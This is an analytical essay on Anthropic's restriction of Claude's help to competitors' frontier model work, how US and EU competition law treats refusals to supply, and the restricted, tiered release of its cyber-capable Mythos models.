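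Anthropic gave commercial, contractual or technical reasons in all of these cases except the ownership rule. With Fable 5, it argued that limiting rivals' work on frontier models would itself make the world safer. It based this argument on a passage in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) about harms the company might cause even if its own models were safe.

A powerful model can help other developers build powerful models sooner. Anthropic can put safeguards on Claude, but it doesn't control the safeguards on other developers' models, so it may be speeding up the development of systems that are as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its contract terms do little to prevent this, because the companies most willing to break them may also be the least careful. Anthropic therefore builds the limit into the product itself.

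A developer has a serious argument for refusing to serve a reckless competitor. A company that sells lock-picking tools has some responsibility for who buys them, and Anthropic would likewise deserve criticism if it knowingly helped a reckless laboratory train a dangerous model. Refusing to help is also much milder than sabotage or a government ban, because the laboratory can still do the work itself.

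However, in a footnote to the same passage, Anthropic said that the overall effect of faster AI development on risk "isn't obvious". It said that speed could increase risk by giving researchers less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and governments less time to regulate. But speed could also reduce risk, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states or by bringing advanced AI before computer hardware becomes extremely plentiful. Someone who accepts all of this has a reason to slow down careless developers, but not necessarily everyone.

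The Risk Report also described somewhat different dangers from the one the limit addresses. Anthropic wrote that it might help other developers through distillation, through leaks or clues about its methods, and by showing that AI is profitable, which attracts investment and leads to more chips being made. Anthropic did not list engineering advice to customers. It expected other frontier developers to use Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes, and did not propose to stop them from using it to build models. Fable 5 is much more capable, which may explain the change. But a limit on customers does not reduce the encouragement that Anthropic's commercial success gives the whole industry.

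The benefit may also be small when a rival has something nearly as good. The effect of the limit depends on the gap between Fable 5 and the best substitute, which will usually be much smaller than the gap between Fable 5 and no AI. As an invented example, suppose engineers doing this kind of work produce 1.5 times as much with Fable 5 as they would without AI, and 1.4 times as much with Opus 4.8. A company that falls back to Opus 4.8 then loses just under 7% of its output on those tasks. It loses less if its own model is better than Opus 4.8, and nothing on tasks that the classifier misses.

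### Whom the limit catches

Anthropic's classifier sorts requests by topic, regardless of whether the person asking runs a careless laboratory, a careful one or a university course. Understanding AI reports critics' fears that the limit would hinder academics who test models or do AI research in the public interest. Few of these academics are about to build a dangerous frontier model.

What counts as frontier work also changes over time. Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel site, wrote on the day of the launch that he had trained his own systems for ranking and matching search results. He was also adapting CLIP, a model that connects images with text, which had been a frontier research project five years earlier. Anthropic says its limit is narrow, and none of its examples clearly covers his work. But a developer that forbids help at the frontier has to keep deciding where the frontier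 is, and if it is too cautious, its customers lose much more than it does.

A limit based on subject is harder to evade than one based on who is asking, because the foreign adversaries who worry Anthropic most can open new accounts. This explains why Anthropic might apply the limit to everyone and then make exceptions, but not why it should keep excluding a developer that proves its identity and its safeguards.

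### The leader's own use

Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path". In the post Goldman quoted, he wrote that the leading laboratory would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do such research. The frontier would still advance, he argued, and power would become less evenly distributed.

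Anthropic's own disclosures support his description. The company reported using Mythos 5 extensively in-house before the launch. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. In its August 2026 Risk Report, covered by SiliconANGLE, the company estimated that its models were speeding up its AI development. It did not think the pace had doubled, the point at which it expects serious concern, but it was less confident of this than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic had an apparently more powerful model that it did not plan to release, and that it was not broadly slowing development. Anthropic can still use a model that it withholds from customers.

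Whether Anthropic can consistently use a tool that it withholds from others depends on which danger it wants to prevent. The Fable 5 system card gives two. The first is the overall pace of AI development. Anthropic contributes to that at least as much as its customers do, so a limit that exempts Anthropic makes little sense. The second is that less careful developers would catch up. A company can consistently keep using a tool that it withholds from people it considers careless, as a hospital may keep drugs that it won't sell to the public.

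Then the justification depends on Anthropic being more careful than the people it excludes. It may well be more careful than many of them, but it has an obvious interest in thinking so, and the rule doesn't distinguish between rivals with poor safeguards and rivals with excellent ones. Howard's worry about power also remains. Anthropic warned in the February Risk Report that very fast automated research could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". That danger may grow if only one company can use the best model for AI research.

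Anthropic can also cite its general argument that its place at the frontier benefits safety, though it says that this place should not be preserved at all costs. But this reasoning could make almost any commercial advantage a safety measure, including taking a customer from OpenAI or raising prices to pay for research. Anthropic therefore can't use it to show that a particular restriction is there for safety.

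Demanding that Anthropic stop using Claude to build Claude would be excessive, but it would be reasonable to ask it to accept the same outside inspection it would want from a careful rival, and to publish how much its strongest models speed up its own work. Anthropic already publishes some of this. It could also say at what rate of progress it would restrict its own engineers, so that its customers would not bear the whole burden of slowing down.

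### What the open-research tradition requires

Another objection is that such restrictions are unfair to the field. Andrew Ng's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) accepts restrictions on hacking and biological weapons but finds the safety case for limiting AI research hollow. Ng, an AI researcher who once led a team at Google, notes that everyone in the field, including Anthropic, has benefited greatly from open research. His former team, for example, published the paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for anyone to use. He asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software, or Google forbidding them to use its search engine to research a rival one.

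*Behold Mythos!*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, takes a similar position, treating the restricted release of Mythos as reasonable but objecting to limits on building competing technology even when users know about them.

Ng is right that Anthropic owes something to people whose published work made its products possible, but whether it owes them its best model is less clear. Publishing a paper shares an idea, whereas serving a model uses computing power for every request and may give a rival better engineering than the rival could do itself. Google published the transformer, but its terms now forbid customers to use its services to develop competing models. Anthropic could meet most of this obligation by publishing research, and it says that it publishes most of its longer-term safety work. Academics have the best claim to more than that, and xAI a much weaker one, because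 academics still publish their work openly and rarely have the money to train a substitute.

His comparison with Microsoft and Google depends on how hard those companies are to avoid. A ban on using the dominant search engine to research competitors would be outrageous largely because people have few good alternatives. Brookings reports that in 2025 Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market for general-purpose models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. It also reports that a company cut off by one could usually switch to another or to a cheap open model from China. That makes any one refusal less harmful, but the harm would grow if all three refused the same customers or if one model moved far ahead.

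### When a commercial reason is enough

The simplest defence of Anthropic does not depend on the safety argument. In his review of the system card, Mowshowitz wrote that the company has "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable or Mythos, even though he allowed that its motive might be partly competition and partly concern about safety.

Anthropic paid to develop Claude, and a competitor has no moral claim to use it to compete with Anthropic. On Heath's view of business ethics, refusing to supply a rival is hard bargaining that competition permits, at least while the rival can buy something similar elsewhere. The refusal is easiest to defend if the developer announces the rule before customers depend on the product, applies it predictably and gives notice before cutting anyone off. Anthropic published its rule in advance but gave Windsurf little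 notice. It also defines a competing product so broadly that customers can't be sure what the rule covers.

The defence does not allow a developer to present a commercial reason as a safety reason, because doing so could gain it leniency it has not earned. People who believe a refusal protects humanity may excuse a broader rule, ask for less evidence and think worse of those who object than if they saw it as a business decision to protect the company's market.

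Dean Ball, who objected particularly to the secrecy, charged that the hidden limit made AI safety look like an excuse for monopoly. People who hear a safety argument for a rule that benefits the developer will reasonably give less weight to the next safety argument, even one about biological weapons, although one bad policy can't show that AI is safe or that Anthropic's other warnings are false. Researchers and officials who never profited from the rule will have more trouble getting people to listen, too.

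Anthropic disclosed its commercial interest more prominently in its developer guide than in the Fable 5 system card. The system card justifies the measures mainly by a danger to the world, though it mentions Anthropic's competing-use clause directly after the safety argument and calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a later heading. The developer guide tells programmers whose requests fail only that a flagged request could help to develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.

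Anthropic seems to have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to restrict how competitors use Claude, but only the commercial one explains why the restriction covers careful rivals. If a competitor adopted safeguards that matched or exceeded Anthropic's, the worry about less careful developers would no longer apply to it. Anthropic's terms would still forbid it to use Claude to train a rival model without permission, and the clause doesn't make good safeguards a ground for permission. If a charity with no interest in profit planned to give away a powerful model without safeguards, the safety reason would be as strong as ever, and Anthropic would surely want to refuse.

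### The limit in later models

Anthropic introduced the restriction with Fable 5 and kept it for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Its help page lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that it blocks or redirects on both models. The developer guide still includes the category and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The guide also covers newer models in Anthropic's cheaper ranges, but it says that safeguards differ by model and does not specify which models have this one. Neither document mentions Fable 5.2, released in November.

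Anthropic now says less about the reason. The opening summary and introduction of the Fable 5.1 system card describe the model's extra safeguards as protection against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and do not mention AI development. Anyone who relied on that description would not learn that a limit on competitors' work was still in force.

Anthropic could narrow the limit by vetting users. According to the same document, Anthropic lets vetted people and organisations use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and planned to do the same for cybersecurity. Anthropic describes no such programme for AI development, although many people in the field work at universities or at companies with published safety frameworks. It is odd that a careful AI researcher can't qualify for help with training infrastructure when a biologist can qualify for help that might contribute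 to a weapon.

Anthropic could offer that access to academic groups whose projects are too small to produce a frontier model, and to any developer whose safeguards match its own. It already compares its precautions with its competitors' when deciding how to apply its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it can't easily object that such comparisons are impossible. Anthropic should not be the only judge of its own rivals, but an outside assessor could make the comparison. Careless developers would then have a reason to improve, which they lack under a rule that excludes them whatever they do.

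Anthropic might still prefer not to help a careful competitor. It would be entitled to refuse, but it would have to defend that refusal as a commercial decision.

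## Does competition law limit refusals to serve competitors?

Competition law lets most companies refuse to supply a rival for any reason. The exceptions apply to companies with great market power, so a court would ask how powerful Anthropic is before it asked whether a refusal was really about safety. If a developer did have that much power, American law would still allow most refusals, but European law would require it to justify many of them.

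### The American rule

The American rule goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate told dealers in advance what prices to charge and refused to supply those who charged something else. The Court held that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, did not forbid this as long as the company did not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. A developer that publishes a ban on competing use and then cuts off customers who ignore it acts much as Colgate did.

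A monopolist has less freedom, because section 2 of the Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market or try to. A plaintiff must first show that the company has monopoly power, roughly the power to raise prices or shut out competitors, in a defined market. The usual evidence is a large market share. In an often-quoted 1945 opinion, Judge Learned Hand considered 90% enough, about 60% doubtful and 33% certainly too little. The plaintiff must then show that the company gained or kept its monopoly through anticompetitive conduct rather than a better product, business skill or luck. A plaintiff who alleges only an attempt must prove a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success.

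The leading example of an unlawful refusal is *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket and usually divided the money according to how many skiers used each mountain. In 1978 Aspen Skiing demanded that Highlands accept a fixed share well below its usual one, and the joint ticket ended when Highlands refused. Aspen Skiing then refused to sell Highlands lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $2.5 million, which the law tripled. The trial judge had told the jury that a refusal was lawful if the company had valid business reasons for it, and the jury evidently found none.

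The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A New York law firm complained that Verizon, which owned the local telephone network, had been slow to fill orders from rival telephone companies. The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished Verizon's case from it. The ski company in *Aspen* had once chosen to cooperate, presumably at a profit, so ending the arrangement suggested that it was giving up money to weaken a rival. It had also refused to sell its rival, even at the retail price, something it already sold to the public. Verizon shared its network only because a statute forced it to, at a price based on cost, and the public could not buy the services in question. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) point out that even the three justices who did not join the majority's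 opinion said nothing in favour of *Aspen*, and that the Court reaffirmed *Trinko* in 2009.

### The European rule

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. A company is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally, by itself, evidence of dominance. Dominance is "generally unlikely" below 40%, but the Commission allows for exceptions, for example if customers depend on the company or its competitors have serious capacity limits. It also warns that large shares may not last in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles.

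A dominant company's duty to its rivals depends largely on whom it built the product for. Oscar Bronner, an Austrian newspaper publisher, wanted a larger competitor, Mediaprint, to carry its paper in Mediaprint's home-delivery network. According to the judgment (reproduced on BAILII), Mediaprint replied that the network had cost it a great deal and that dominance did not oblige it to subsidise its competitors. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that built something solely for its own use must share it with a rival only if the rival cannot do without it, the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that rival, and nothing objectively justifies the refusal. If the rival could use a substitute, even a less advantageous one, its claim normally fails.

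The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) made it easier to establish abuse when a company refuses access to a product it built for others to use. The energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, that helped drivers find charging stations. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. The Court held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could succeed without the platform, provided that the company built the platform for others to use and that access would make the app more attractive. It can be an abuse even if the app's maker and its competitors kept growing. Google could defend itself by showing that access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to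 do the work needed for access within a reasonable time, and could charge for it where appropriate. Conventus Law's *Italy the Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM’s decision* reports that Google lost its final appeal against the authority's decision.

Noerr's *Easier access to non-essential digital platforms and other facilities* explains that a company shows whom it built a platform for by letting other companies use it. *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a dominant company probably breaks the law if it opens an asset to others and later hinders particular users.

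The Commission's guidelines follow this approach. The law firm Freshfields objects that they emphasise cases that help the Commission intervene and are not a neutral summary of the law. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the courts may be moving towards the same approach. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect abuse to become easier to prove after a July 2026 judgment in which the Court of Justice upheld a €4.1 billion fine on Google.

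### How much power Anthropic has

The usual evidence of Anthropic's market power is an estimate that it had 40% of the enterprise market in 2025. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic and gains if other people think Anthropic is winning. It is also based on what businesses spend on APIs, so a court that included chatbot subscriptions in the market might find that OpenAI's share is much larger.

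The estimate is old for such a fast-moving market. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had half of the same market at the end of 2023, so it lost nearly half its share in two years. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 may have taken its share well above 40%, but nobody can calculate that without comparable figures for its rivals.

Brookings cites an estimate by the research firm CB Insights that covers coding tools but not the models behind them. It gives GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code about a quarter of the market each, and more than 70% together. Claude Code was therefore one of three leading tools, even though Anthropic also supplied the model that Cursor largely relied on.

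### Windsurf's claim in both systems

If Windsurf had sued Anthropic in the United States after losing most of its access to Claude in June 2025, its case would have resembled Aspen more than Trinko. No statute had forced Anthropic to supply Windsurf, Anthropic sold the same models to the public, and it was turning away a paying customer. Jared Kaplan's remark about not selling Claude to OpenAI would have helped show that rivalry was a motive.

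Anthropic would answer that it was short of computing power. A ski company with room on its lifts loses money by turning skiers away, but a developer that can't meet demand can sell the same capacity to someone else. Dropping one customer therefore doesn't show that it is giving up profit to hurt a rival. A jury might accept this, or might ask why the shortage affected Windsurf and not Cursor.

The case would probably never reach a jury, because a 40% share is well below what American courts usually require for monopoly power. Windsurf could argue for a narrower market, such as models for coding, but Ramzanali and Rajan report that three suppliers shared 86% of that market, which would leave Windsurf with two major alternatives. It would also be difficult to show that Anthropic was trying to monopolise coding tools if Claude Code had only about a quarter of sales. Programmers who lost Claude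 inside Windsurf would be even less likely to win. The law firm that sued in Trinko was a customer of Verizon's rival, and three justices would have dismissed its case for that reason alone, because any harm to the firm followed from harm to the rival.

Windsurf would have a much stronger claim in Europe if it could prove that Anthropic was dominant. Because Anthropic built its API for other companies, Windsurf would have to show that Claude made its product more attractive and that losing access could hinder competition, but not that it couldn't survive without Claude. Windsurf was also an existing customer that competed with Claude Code, and the European Commission lists cutting off such customers as a possible abuse if their orders are normal.

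Dominance would be the hardest element for Windsurf to prove. A 40% share is right at the threshold below which the Commission considers dominance unlikely, and the Court of Justice once found a company dominant with between 40% and 45%. But Anthropic had two large rivals, OpenAI and Google, and market shares were changing quickly. Windsurf might argue that these rivals had too little computing power to replace Claude, since the Commission takes competitors' capacity limits into account. It would need evidence about both companies, because a shortage at Anthropic wouldn't show that they had one too.

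A company such as xAI, which trains its own models, would have a weaker claim than Windsurf. Anthropic's terms have long forbidden customers to train competing models on Claude, so Anthropic could argue that it never opened its platform for that purpose. If a developer kept a model entirely in-house, a rival would have to meet the strict Bronner conditions. Because a dominant developer takes on wider duties once it opens a model to others, it has some reason not to sell its best model at all.

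If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refused to serve the same start-up, European law might treat them as collectively dominant. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) explains that companies can be collectively dominant if they act together on a market, even through tacit coordination. The Commission admits it has rarely brought cases based on tacit coordination.

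AI developers have also been the ones seeking access in disputes. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted final decision requiring Google to implement measures* (2026) describes a July decision on how Google must open Android to other companies' AI services. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on designated large platforms without proof of abuse in each case. The law firm Quinn Emanuel also mentions a Commission investigation of Meta over WhatsApp's policy on other companies' AI chatbots. A developer that benefits from such cases will find it harder to argue that its own customers should have no right of access.

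### Safety as a defence

A developer with a monopoly could still try to justify a refusal on safety grounds. The jury in Aspen had to consider whether the company had valid business reasons for its refusal. Avoiding lawsuits or damage to the developer's reputation would probably count as a business reason for refusing a reckless laboratory, but it is less clear that protecting the public from another company's product would count.

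In Europe a dominant company must show that its conduct is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. White & Case lists threats to a service's security and a "genuine and objectively defined public interest objective" among the accepted reasons. Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals would have to rely on the public interest reason, because the danger comes from models that other companies might build rather than from a threat to Claude.

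An older case would count against Anthropic. Hilti, which made nail guns, obstructed the use of other companies' nails in its guns and defended this by saying the nails were unsafe. In 1991 a European court rejected this defence, reasoning that public authorities could deal with dangerous products and that it was not a dominant company's task to remove them on its own initiative. Anthropic could reply that authorities have much less power over unsafe AI models than over unsafe nails. It would still struggle to show that banning careful and careless rivals alike was proportionate.

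A company's public statements can also matter in Europe. The European Commission is more suspicious of a dominant company that favours its own products if people expected it to be neutral or open and it departs from this without good reason or transparency. A general promise to make AI safe does not create that expectation, and Anthropic's published ban on competing uses is evidence against it. A developer that had advertised equal access for everyone would face more legal risk.

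### The proposal for neutral access

Since American antitrust law offers app makers little help, Ramzanali and Rajan propose a new rule modelled on net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should treat all internet traffic alike. Under their rule, a company that sells access to a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as Claude) could not unreasonably discriminate among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. It would have to treat its own applications, and start-ups it had invested in, the same as other customers. It could still sell different tiers of service at different prices.

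Ramzanali and Rajan's model legislation adapts a section of the Communications Act of 1934 and adds bans on favouring affiliates when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, and using an app's confidential business information to compete with it. Providers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on denying service. Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under this legislation. They want Congress to pass it because a Federal Trade Commission regulation would face legal challenges and lawsuits would deal with only one developer at a time.

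The draft covers anyone who offers a foundation model, so Windsurf would not have to prove monopoly power. That would make the law easy to use, but it would impose the same duties on a new developer that has 1% of the market and can't shut anyone out. The draft also defines "foundation model" so loosely that the term might include many ordinary machine-learning products. Applying the law only above a minimum market share or revenue would solve most of this problem.

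The model legislation has no general safety exception. A provider could refuse to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls, which would probably cover most of Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers. It could also act against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity and respond to security incidents. These exceptions would not clearly let a provider turn away an American laboratory that was careless but broke no law.

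Anthropic would have to argue that a careless laboratory is not "similarly situated" to a careful one, or that treating them differently is reasonable. Both arguments seem possible, but only if Anthropic distinguished between the two. Its limit on help with frontier model development applies to all outside customers, so it might not count as discrimination among them. Ramzanali and Rajan say that neutrality should cover a provider's own uses, but their draft legal text refers only to customers, including those the provider owns, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's own researchers would count. A better rule would let providers refuse a customer because of a specific, documented danger, provided that they applied the same standard to themselves and showed a regulator their evidence.

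### The case against forced supply

In Trinko, the Court worried that a duty to share would weaken the incentive to invest. A coding company with guaranteed access to Claude would have less reason to train its own model, and Anthropic would have less reason to improve Claude if rivals could immediately build on every improvement.

The Court also thought judges were badly suited to setting prices and terms of supply. AI developers replace their models every few months and constantly adjust their capacity and classifiers. A court that ordered Anthropic to supply Windsurf fairly would soon have to decide whether Anthropic was slowing its responses to Windsurf out of hostility or because its servers were overloaded.

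These objections are weaker for an API than for Verizon's network. Anthropic already publishes prices that a court could start from. The Court also relied on the fact that telephone regulators had already penalised Verizon. It said antitrust enforcement is worth its disadvantages where no regulation serves the same purpose, and app makers have no comparable regulator to protect their access to models.

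Another objection is that the market will solve the problem. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares early antitrust action in AI to arresting people for crimes they have not yet committed. He recalls that Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable until the iPhone arrived. He writes mainly about partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, but the same argument applies to refusals. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has great power for only a few months but can do lasting damage in that time.

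OpenAI's lost market share is consistent with either account. For a start-up, it matters more whether it can switch suppliers before its customers leave. Windsurf quickly turned to Gemini but still lost some users to competitors. Windsurf's experience supports a duty to give reasonable notice, which a court could supervise much more easily than a permanent duty to supply.

A developer can describe a commercial refusal as a safety measure, and a rival can describe a real safety measure as discrimination. Suppose a developer blocks a biology start-up for making dangerous requests, and the start-up also competes with one of the developer's products. The developer might restore access to avoid a long lawsuit, even if the danger was real. If someone then used the model to make a weapon, no court could undo the harm, whereas a court can compensate a start-up for a wrongful refusal.

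### Enforcing competing-use clauses

A developer can cut off a customer that breaks a competing-use clause without going to court. It needs a court only to win damages or to stop the customer from using answers it already has. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that such claims would succeed. They argue that copyright mostly does not protect model outputs, so the developer may have nothing to license, and that federal copyright law may override contracts that try to create similar protection. They expect courts to be even less willing to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful use.

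A developer's best claim under a competing-use clause would be against a direct customer, who accepted the terms. Someone who gets Claude's answers from another person usually hasn't agreed to any terms. In practice the clause serves mainly as a warning about when the developer will end service, and European competition law might still require a dominant developer to justify ending it.

### Agreements to slow down

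Developers face more legal risk when they act together than when they act alone. In Trinko, the Supreme Court called collusion "the supreme evil of antitrust". Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone has a monopoly. Article 101 of the EU treaty contains a similar ban.

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months to finish safety tests, customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies would be free of pressure from one another, which is also what members of a cartel want. If the three agreed to stop supplying a laboratory that they considered reckless, the laboratory could call it a boycott. Good intentions might not protect them, because in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding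 protected the public from unsafe work. An agreement to share testing methods would carry much less legal risk, because the companies would still compete on their products.

Colgate suggests that companies can also reduce the risk by each announcing its own policy and acting on it alone. Anthropic's commitments to match its competitors' precautions take roughly this form, since they depend on what competitors do but not on any agreement with them. If companies privately discussed who will pause and when, such policies could become evidence of a secret agreement.

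Developers might also set up a joint body, for example to decide which laboratories are careful enough to use the strongest models. The Court noted in Trinko that when companies jointly exclude an outsider, a judge can simply order them to admit it on equal terms. Publishing criteria that any laboratory could meet would make a lawsuit from an excluded laboratory less likely. A general pause probably needs a government to require or authorise it, and a government could bind developers that would never agree to one.

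## How should access to a model judged too dangerous for everyone be shared out?

Anthropic, rather than a regulator or joint body, decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to put on general sale, so it chose a restricted release, which means offering a model only to users the developer has selected or vetted. Excluding almost everyone requires more justification than cutting off one rival, because the company has to justify each exception as well as the exclusion.

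### From invitation to application

The programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure" also got access. That description was the closest Anthropic came to publishing a criterion for access. WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor, noted that the names of these organisations were not public and that nobody could sign up. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for participants.

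In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and gave a clearer reason for choosing them. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

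A week later Anthropic offered Glasswing partners an upgrade to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. In August it began to offer some of the benefits of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can steer the model. Someone who receives only a suggested patch can do much less harm. Anthropic therefore let large business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through its Claude Security product, and began working with security companies to build the model into their tools.

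Since October any security team with a paid account has been able to apply for access to Mythos models, under criteria that Anthropic publishes in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
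| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Small firms can meet the criteria. A testing company without a well-known accreditation can qualify for the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top tier. Anthropic says rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but it describes no appeal to anyone else.

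Price is no longer much of a barrier. Mythos 5.2, the November version, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI, by contrast, sold its models generally and relaxed the safeguards for people it had verified. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing, along with $10 million in API grants. The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a system of identity checks for security work with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI gave an example using a known flaw in React, a widely used web-programming library. In OpenAI's example, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in) and offered a scanner for vulnerable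 versions instead. For a verified user, the same model built a vulnerable test server and the exploit.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is sensible but vague, and probably easier for a famous company to demonstrate than for an unknown researcher. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence gives applicants a better idea of what they have to prove.

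### Was Mythos Preview dangerous enough?

A restricted release makes sense only if the model could do much more damage than those already on sale. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, but adds that AI models had already been improving rapidly in this field.

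By May some reports were less alarming. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) said outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) nevertheless quoted an unnamed person who said Mythos could find more bugs than earlier models, even with a weaker prompt. That matters more for amateurs than for experts, who could already write the long instructions older models needed.

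In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, it concluded that the jump in the ability to write exploits was real and large, putting the model about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5. The practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear, because Glasswing partners had reported many more flaws but had also spent much more on looking for them.

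Attackers need working exploits, while defenders can often repair a flaw without one, though an exploit helps to show which repairs are urgent. Epoch's finding on exploits therefore supports keeping the unguarded model away from strangers. Its finding on discovery makes it harder to say how much the chosen partners gained from access. Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but some partners might have found many of these by spending as much on an older model.

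Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. But OpenAI had launched it with safeguards, so its record is evidence that a guarded model can go on general sale and little evidence about an unguarded one. Anthropic said it was waiting because it had no adequate safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built them, and on 9 June it launched Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough. Fable 5 blocked a great deal of harmless work, so Anthropic may have been able to launch it that soon partly because it accepted much less precise safeguards than it wanted.

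Withholding a model is also good publicity. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, compared the Mythos announcement to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a critic who said Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The British tests partly address this complaint, but a developer that profits from a model's reputation for being dangerous should also let independent sceptics test it.

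### Who gets the head start

The best argument for Glasswing is that repairing widely used software protects far more people than those at the company that makes the repair. If the Linux Foundation's partners fix a flaw in Linux, every hospital that installs the update is safer, even if it has no connection to Anthropic. Giving the model first to organisations whose code reaches the most people is a reasonable way to use the short period before attackers have something similar. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

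Every additional user also increases the risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that each organisation independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5%. With 200 it is about 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need advanced cyber tools. At that rate, it could not safely give them all the unguarded model, but it could give many of them patches and scan results.

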